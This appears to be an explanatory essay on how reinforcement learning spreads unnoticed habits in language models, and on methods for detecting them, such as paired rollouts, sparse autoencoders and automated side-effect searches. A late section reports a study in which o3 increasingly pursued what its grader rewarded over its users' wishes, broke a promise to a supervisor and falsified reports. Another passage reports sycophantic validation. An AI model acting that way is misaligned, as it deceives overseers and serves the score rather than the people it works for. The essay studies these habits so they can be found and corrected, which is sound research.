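The statistician Ronald Fisher made the case for randomisation in the 1920s and 1930s, largely through crop trials. Suppose a researcher tests a fertiliser on 100 plots, and half of them drain badly, though nobody knows this. If the researcher picks 50 plots at random to fertilise, the treated and untreated groups will on average contain the same share of badly drained plots. The same is true of every other characteristic the plots already had. In a single trial the two shares will still differ by chance, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 10 percentage points. With 10,000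 plots, it falls to about one point.

Sampling from a language model resembles a factorial design with a separate draw for each token, except that the model sets the probabilities. The model calculates probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and the sampler then uses a random number to pick one. Everything settled before the draw is the same whichever token comes up, including the difficulty of the prompt, any earlier mistakes and the network's internal activity. So if one token leads to success more often than another after the same text, the choice of token caused the difference.

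Policy-gradient training uses these draws automatically. Leaving out the division by σ, the average push on token v after text s is

π(v | s) × [Q(s, v) − V(s)]

where Q is the expected reward once the model has written v, and V is the expected reward just before the choice.

Suppose a model sets up an equation in half of its rollouts on word problems, and doing so raises its success rate from 30% to 70%. When it writes an equation, it calls the unknown α 80% of the time and x 20% of the time. Nobody has noticed this preference, and the letter doesn't affect the answer. The success rate is 70% with either letter, so the average push on α when the model chooses a letter is zero, and random sampling correctly gives the habit no credit even though nobody has named it.

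### Where the balance stops

A random draw balances only differences that existed before the draw. In a drug trial, random assignment evens out the patients' ages and earlier illnesses, but only the patients who take the drug get its side effects. If the drug works and doctors prescribe it more often, the side effects become more common too. Similarly, α spreads with equations, as "let me double-check" spread with lists. If training raises the share of rollouts with an equation from 50% to 90%, the share containing α rises from 40% to 72%.

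The model samples the letter for a variable separately, so it could write an equation with x. Other habits are chosen together with the successful strategy in a single decision. For example, opening an answer with a Python function sets both the method and the layout that follows. If that opening leads to more correct answers, sampling it shows that the method and format together helped, but the model has no later choice that would let it use the method without the format.

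Randomisation also helps only if both symbols appear often enough to compare. If α appears in 99.9% of equations, a sample of 10,000 equations contains about ten with x. The success rate of those ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the comparison is fair but too imprecise to be much use.

Finally, the draws measure how a token affects the reward, not how the resulting update affects other text. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a formula for the change in a rollout's probability. Like the formula from Shang and colleagues, it adds up the influence of other outputs, and it includes rollouts for other prompts and a separate term for batch noise. Suppose that each update from training on equations also raises by 0.2% the odds that the model labels the points in an email with Greek letters. If the habit starts at 1%, it reaches about 35% after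 2,000 updates. This happens even though no email earned a reward, and a perfect estimate of how Greek letters affect the reward in mathematics would not reveal it.

In the persona selection model proposed by Anthropic, a language model can simulate a vast range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. If that is right, such links are more likely, because rewarding one trait of a character could also bring out other traits that usually go with it in human writing. Randomising individual words would not separate traits that the model had learned as a set.

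### How many environments would it take?

The model picks its own letters, but only the trainer can vary cues such as whether a user's hint is right. Before the current language models, theorists studied how many different environments a learner needs if nobody has identified the misleading cues. They studied predictors, which learn to guess a label from features, rather than reinforcement learning.

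*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) starts from the idea that a genuine feature keeps the same relation to the label everywhere, while a misleading one does not. Suppose a predictor judges whether answers are correct, and answers that agree with the user's hint are correct 90% of the time in one environment and 50% in another. The best weight to put on agreement then differs between the two environments. The method looks for features whose best weights w are the same in every environment, by minimising the average over environments of

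R_e + λ‖∇_w R_e‖²

where R_e is the prediction error in environment e. The second term is zero when no small change to the weights would reduce the error there.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when this succeeds. In its model, each label is +1 or −1, and every feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the label. For misleading features, the centre also depends on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features, has unlimited data, and knows which environment each example came from. If the mixture is linear and there are more environments than misleading features, the method finds the best predictor that ignores the misleading features. If there are no more environments than misleading features, the method relies on misleading features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training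 error than the best one that avoids them.

The threshold comes from counting equations. A weighted combination of misleading features passes as genuine if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and there is one weight per misleading feature. Suppose two equally noisy features are associated with the label at strengths 0.9 and 0.3 in one environment, and 0.5 and 0.7 in another. Their sum has a strength of 1.2 in both, so it looks genuine. In a third environment where both strengths are 0.5, the sum has a strength of 1.0, and no combination of the two features passes in all three.

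*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proves, without assuming normal distributions, that a related method removes every misleading feature in a broader class of linear problems, but this method also needs more environments than misleading features. Fewer environments may be enough in practice. The theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires more environments as the number of parameters in the representation grows, but two were often enough in the paper's experiments.

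The guarantees are much weaker without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a non-linear predictor can be nearly optimal by the method's own measure, and nearly match the ideal predictor on the training data, while still depending on misleading features elsewhere. In environments far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like one trained without the method. It is almost always wrong where the misleading correlations are reversed.

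Very little of this arithmetic transfers directly to a language model, because the model is far from linear and trainers optimise it for average reward. The count also doesn't apply to the model's own choices. A predictor can only observe features, but a language model can sample different words for the same prompt, so a single environment can be enough to estimate a word's effect. The count is still a useful warning about cues in the prompt, because environments help only if they differ in the relevant feature. The coin's position did not vary across CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, so they amounted to one environment for that feature.

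### Can a learner find the divisions by itself?

The theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes that the learner knows which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (2022) shows that without this information, identifying the stable features is impossible in general. Suppose that in the pooled data, two features each match the label 80% of the time, independently of each other. The data could come from two environments where the first feature matches 80% of the time in both, while the second matches 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The same pooled data could also come from two environments with the features' roles reversed, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature is stable.

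Trainers of language models know which prompt and dataset each rollout came from, but the cue's reliability may not differ between those groups. If hints are right 70% of the time in every dataset, trainers can't learn anything about hints by dividing the rollouts by dataset.

Another approach would be to break the model's output down automatically into its separate factors and check each one. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a limit on this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Disentangling means finding a representation in which each component tracks one underlying factor. The theorem states that for any data generated by two or more independent factors, a different set of factors, each a mixture of the originals, would generate exactly the same data.

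Suppose "length" and "formality" are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and follow that curve. Someone who sees only the texts can't tell whether the writer varied length and formality or the two mixtures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data doesn't help. The learner needs either some supervision or assumptions that favour one description over another.

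The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, since the commentary adds that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right factors anyway. Rollouts also come with rewards and prompts, which are a form of supervision. But the theorem doesn't cover the most troublesome habits, which accompany a useful strategy and are therefore dependent on it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, limits the theorem to independent factors, though the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones.

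### Five tools and one unnoticed letter

The tool that could hold back the preference for α depends on how the preference spreads. It could become more common by chance, rise along with equations, or reach emails through shared parameters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework helps once someone has chosen a trait to measure, but for an unnamed habit, the trainer has to choose tools without knowing how the habit spreads.

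| Tool | Luck | Correlation with equations | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces only the noise |
| Higher temperature | Keeps alternatives available longer | Weakens it slightly | No direct effect |
| More environments | Little effect | Weakens it if some tasks don't suit equations | Helps only where the habit loses reward |
| KL penalty | Pulls the habit back to its starting share | Limits it, along with learning | Limits it on prompts where the penalty applies |
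| Averaging trained models | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces only what differs between runs |

Increasing the prompts per update from 128 to 512 halves the random push on α but takes four times as many rollouts. It doesn't change the rise that comes with equations.

A higher temperature makes x less likely to disappear from the samples, but it also causes more errors. Even then, α occurs only in rollouts with an equation.

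Adding environments can give a misleadingly good result. Suppose the trainer adds an equal number of puzzles that are easier without an equation, and the model learns to use equations in 90% of the word problems and 10% of the puzzles. The share of answers with α is then 72% on word problems and 8% on puzzles, which averages to the original 40%. Someone who tracked only the average would see no change, although α had become much more common on word problems.

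#### A penalty on all drift

The KL penalty is the only one of the five that acts directly on every change in the model's output. It subtracts β × KL(π‖π₀) from the average reward, where π₀ is a saved copy of the model, usually from the start of training, and

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum covers all possible answers y. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

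π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β)

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the ratio they started with. After an equation, α and x would stay at four to one, and the KL penalty would correct any drift caused by luck. The penalty preserves the model's initial habits, good or bad, whereas an entropy bonus would push α and x towards equal shares.

The penalty doesn't stop α from rising with equations. When β is small, the optimum is close to the starting model's answers with the wrong ones filtered out. Because 70% of the correct answers use equations, α appears in 56% of the final answers, up from 40%. With β = 1, α rises only to 47%, but 27% of the answers are still wrong. The penalty limits both the letter and the equations because it can't separate them.

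The penalty's pull against chance drift is also weak at the small weights that allow a model to learn. If the model went from using α in 80% of equations to using it in 95%, a β of 0.01 would give a penalty of about 0.001 per equation, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Nothing else opposes that pull on average, so it could still bring the habit back toward 80% over a long training run. But the penalty limits drift in emails only if the trainer includes prompts for emails when calculating it, and the same is true of any other kind of prompt.

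Hitchhiking still occurred in experiments that used the penalty. Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during training with a small KL penalty, and the features that correlated with reward still moved. Features with almost no initial correlation mostly stayed near their starting levels, apart from some temporary changes. The study didn't include a run without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' GRPO models also converged on one answer format despite a strengthened penalty.

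#### Averaging separate runs

A trainer can also train several copies of the same starting model, each with different random draws, and average their parameters. Write the parameters of run i as

θ_i = θ₀ + c + u_i

where θ₀ is the starting point, c is the change that all the runs have in common on average, and u_i is what is peculiar to run i. The average of n runs keeps θ₀ and c. If the u_i are independent, their contribution shrinks by a factor of √n, so 16 runs reduce it to a quarter.

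Averaging would therefore reduce a preference for α that arose by luck in one run. But if equations help in every run, the preference for α rises in every run, and that rise is part of c. Greek letters in emails would also become more common in every run, and that rise would be part of c, if they follow from how the starting network shares its parameters.

For small changes, averaging the parameters of four runs with 128 prompts per update should remove about as much noise as one run with 512, using the same number of rollouts. This prediction comes from algebra that also assumes the model's behaviour changes roughly in proportion to its parameters. If the runs have moved far apart, their average may not be useful, because the parameters halfway between two good models can produce a bad one. A trainer could test the prediction by counting a habit in each of several runs and then in their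 average.

### Sixty runs from one model

Some habits appear to be specific to a run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with GRPO, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were about the model itself, including questions about its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. When requesting the grade, Zhong told the model in half of the runs that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, and in the other half only asked for a grade.

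All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model wrote like a Party loyalist, another declared its love for the universe, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model had always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, while trained versions claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings or be conscious, which the untrained model had always denied. Within each group of 30 runs, the starting model, prompts and request were the same, so the divergence must have begun with chance differences in sampling.

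Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Two of those choices probably made luck matter more than it usually would. Each update used only four groups of 16 rollouts, which makes the random push on a habit about four times as large as with 128 groups of eight. The reward also came from the model being trained. If a run drifted towards a certain style, the model's ratings could start to favour that style, whereas a program that checks arithmetic gives the same answer the same score throughout. The experiment shows that luck can decide a model's habits when the reward can change during training, but it doesn't measure how far runs with a fixed reward would diverge.

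The habits within a run also seem to have changed together, since Zhong found the models largely self-consistent across questions. This fits Anthropic's idea that training selects a character rather than a list of separate traits, though a reward that a model sets for itself may also favour consistency.

Many of the trained models shared a tendency to answer yes to any question, which made their claims to have feelings harder to interpret. Averaging the runs might have weakened the separate personas, but it would probably have left much of this shared tendency in place. Comparing the runs with one another would also fail to reveal a habit that all 60 had acquired.

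## How are unsuspected habits found?

Developers and researchers have learned of unsuspected habits from users' complaints, from comparing versions of a model, and from theorists who predicted a habit before anyone measured it.

### Two words added to a check

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit had not shown up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric, so a check without those two words could easily have missed it.

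The rise didn't look alarming until staff and users noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The model therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

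To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the rollouts with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as training made mentions of the creatures more common in Nerdy responses, it also made them more common in other responses, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had doubled from 10% to 20% of Nerdy responses, they would also have risen from 0.1% to about 0.2% of the others.

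OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone, but this doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. If Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the mentions, removing the personality would cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the model were unchanged.

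The remedies also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

### A faulty reward or a passenger?

The goblins were only partly a case of hitchhiking. With the Nerdy prompt, the reward was higher for answers that mentioned goblins, so the habit came at least partly from a faulty reward, like the one that favoured hedging words. Goblins also became more common without that prompt, where the Nerdy reward never applied, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt.

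Even with the Nerdy prompt, the evidence is observational. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but an answer with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may be what raised the reward. A paired test could separate the two by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word such as "nuisance", leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring both versions. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

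The 76.2% figure also measures how widespread the preference was but not how strong. The smallest number of datasets that could produce it is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. Tossing a coin 21 times would give 16 or more heads about 1.3% of the time, so the preference is unlikely to be pure chance, though datasets from one training run may not be independent.

Penalising the words would remove most of the problem if the reward favoured the words themselves, but if it favoured whimsy, the model would probably use other whimsical words instead. In later searches, OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which fits a reward for whimsy better. Removing the reward, as OpenAI did, works in either case.

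### Habits that pass to the next model

Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A habit can pass from one model to the next this way even if the new model's training never rewards it.

Selecting good outputs can also strengthen an incidental habit. Suppose a word appears in 4% of a model's answers, and the developer keeps the better-rated half as training examples. If 60% of the answers with the word fall in that half, the word appears in 4.8% of the examples (0.04 × 0.6 / 0.5). A model that reproduces the examples accurately will use the word at the same rate, and after five such rounds the rate will be about 10%.

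OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from reused outputs and how much from reinforcement learning. This matters because a habit inherited from reused outputs is already present when reinforcement learning starts. A KL penalty towards the starting model would help preserve the habit, and it might not show up in a comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning. To find it, the developer would have to compare the model with an older one or with human writing.

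### When is a common word a tic?

OpenAI's search also found "frog", but most of its uses were legitimate because people ask about frogs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. By this definition, frequency alone can't identify a tic, since technical terms need repeating and reassurance may suit someone who has shared bad news. A model's writing should be compared with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience.

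They propose two measures. Incidence is the share of responses that contain a pattern. Unwarranted incidence is the share of responses in which a human judge considers at least one use of the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate. If "frog" has an incidence of 2% and is out of place in a tenth of those responses, its unwarranted incidence is 0.2%. For "goblin" in answers about software, the two figures would probably be close.

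The second measure takes much more work because someone has to read each response in context. Judges also disagree, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how often they do. Longer responses need an adjustment too, since any phrase is more likely to appear in them. Without it, a model that merely wrote more would appear to have acquired many new tics.

Some searches don't need a list of suspected words. Wu and colleagues describe work by Kobak and others, who searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had become unexpectedly common. Kobak and others estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. A developer could compare how often each word appears in responses from two versions of a model, and a 175% rise would stand out unless the word was very rare.

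A search over thousands of words will find some that became more frequent by chance, so Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. They also warn that banning words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgements. For example, a model that stops writing "great question" may still agree with a user's mistaken claim.

The review gathers existing studies and users' reports and contains no new measurements of models. It found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Users' posts can suggest tics to test, but they can't show how common a tic is, because nobody knows how many unremarkable responses went unmentioned.

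### Features inside the network

Word counts can't reveal a habit that has no fixed wording. One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a combination of features. Each feature responds to some pattern in the text, though often nobody knows which.

Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features while Qwen3.5-2B-Base trained on mathematics. They took these from an autoencoder with 32,768 features, which kept the 100 most active at each token. Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each feature's peak activity in a response correlated with a correct answer. They chose the five features with the strongest positive correlations, the five with the strongest negative ones and five with almost none, and checked the choices on a separate set of questions. The correlations in the first set ranged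 from about −0.40 to +0.27.

They then used the Price equation to estimate how much every chosen feature changed in each of the 20 updates in three training runs, and compared these estimates with the changes they measured in fresh responses. The correlation was 0.98 and the slope was 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both.

Despite this close match, the method does not forecast habits. The estimate takes responses from the model before an update and weights each one by how much more or less probable the updated model makes it. The trainer therefore needs the updated model, and could measure the feature in it directly. A forecast would also require a rule for how the covariance changes as training continues. Repeating the first update's change would have failed here, because the features levelled off within about five updates.

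The correlations measured before training were more useful as a warning, because they generally predicted whether a feature would become more or less active. A trainer could use the same ranking to choose which features to examine before a long run.

The Price equation needs a scoring function, a rule that assigns a number to each response, for every habit it tracks. The autoencoder supplies 32,768 of these without anyone naming a habit, but someone would still have to work out what each feature means. The trainer can't tell from a rise in feature 30,882 whether the model has become more careful or started using more semicolons. Testing all the features at a threshold of two standard deviations would also produce about 1,500 false alarms.

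The experiment trained only the layers after the one that the autoencoder read. The same response therefore always received the same feature scores, and any change in scores during training came from the model writing different text. This also meant that the experiment couldn't detect a change in the model's computation that left its text unchanged. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the earlier layers may be impractical in real training. If those layers are trained too, a feature's meaning may drift, and the trainer would need to recheck it along the way. The experiment also considered only features active in at least 10% of responses, which would probably have excluded a feature for goblins.

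### Searching for side effects automatically

A language model can also describe possible habits. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts to a model before and after a change to it, and group the prompts by subject. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a short hypothesis about how the two versions differ.

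A cheaper model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that were not given to GPT-5. It receives the hypothesis and a single response, without a label showing which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the original model. If the hypothesis is useful, responses from the two versions should get different ratings. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random one from the changed model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They set the threshold for accepting hypotheses so that, on average, no more than 5% of those accepted should be false.

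Researchers tested whether the search could find a known difference by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to act as a particular character, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. They ran the search four times for each of 36 characters, using groups of prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the character, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis. The rate was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, perhaps because the model tended to avoid playing that part. Another language model judged which hypotheses matched the characters. It agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (77%).

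They then examined three real changes to models: training on another model's reasoning, editing ten stored facts, and making a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test on average across three runs.

| Change | Personality prompts (of 135) | Sentence completions (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
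| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The edited model showed the kind of unexpected behavior that such a search is meant to find. One of the ten edits changed a man's last home to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often drifted into talk of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and sometimes described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm. A standard test of the same model's yes-or-no answers had found almost no change.

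At a 5% error rate, about five of the 108 accepted hypotheses in the top row could be false. That rate applies to whole hypotheses, which often combine several differences. One correctly described difference may be enough to tell the models apart, even if the others are wrong. The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the judge. For the edited model, the average fell from about 29 to 14 or 17 when the researchers used other language models as judges.

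Pope and colleagues didn't try the method on reinforcement learning, but a trainer could use it to compare saved versions of a model from the same run, at a modest cost of about nine cents per hypothesis. The trainer would need to change the instructions, which tell GPT-5 to concentrate on content more than style, because a pet word is a matter of style. The search also can't explain the differences it finds, so the trainer would still need to find out whether a habit earned reward, accompanied something that did, or spread from other prompts.

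### A habit that looks like good behaviour

Some habits have names because researchers expected them. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward and does that, whatever its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for this habit in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Reward-seeking is more serious than a habit of mentioning goblins, and it isn't incidental, because a model earns reward by correctly guessing what the grader will reward.

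When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a well-intentioned one. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write in different styles.

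The documents must describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users shared it and follow it for the users' sake. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test.

The researchers checked the method on models trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model hadn't learned its role well.

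o3's tendency to side with the grader grew across four versions saved from early to late in the run. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

The largest effect concerned honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

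The late version could score well on an ordinary honesty test if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the same reason, varied training tasks may not remove the habit. Wrong hints reduce the reward for copying, but a reward-seeking model that correctly identifies what each grader rewards loses nothing on any task. Choosing tasks by regret wouldn't help either, because the model's regret is zero on all of them.

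The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so if researchers used it on another model and found no reward-seeking, the documents could have failed.

In the o3 versions, the habit sometimes also showed in the model's reasoning. On tests designed to bring it out, the model reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts. Reading the reasoning is another way to discover habits, but it misses habits the model acts on without writing about them.

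### From a name to a test

Once someone notices a possible habit, the trainer can write a scoring function for it, measure it in fresh samples, and use paired rollouts to find out whether it earns reward. The result helps the trainer choose a remedy, such as correcting the reward, adding tasks on which the habit fails, or applying a penalty. The trainer then measures the habit again, including on prompts unlike those used in training, and checks whether another habit has replaced it. OpenAI took several months to do this for the goblins, and by then the next model had begun training with the habit in its data.

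The process depends on somebody noticing the habit, which is unlikely if it looks normal or if people enjoy it. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice became less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred the assistants that gave it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively validating. The company's standard evaluations and users' preference ratings had not revealed the problem.

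Rare habits are hard to find even with an automated search. If a habit appears in 1% of a model's responses, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it. If GPT-5 proposed the habit anyway, it would still be hard to confirm. Pope and colleagues' largest tests used 400 responses, half from each version of the model, so only about two responses from the changed model would show the habit. If two of the 400 responses had it, both would come from the changed model about a quarter of the time even if the change had no effect on the habit.

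Pope and colleagues suggest adjusting the prompts during a search to concentrate on subjects where the two versions differ most. That could have uncovered the goblins quickly if the search had included prompts with the Nerdy personality. It would help much less with a habit that is equally rare on every subject.
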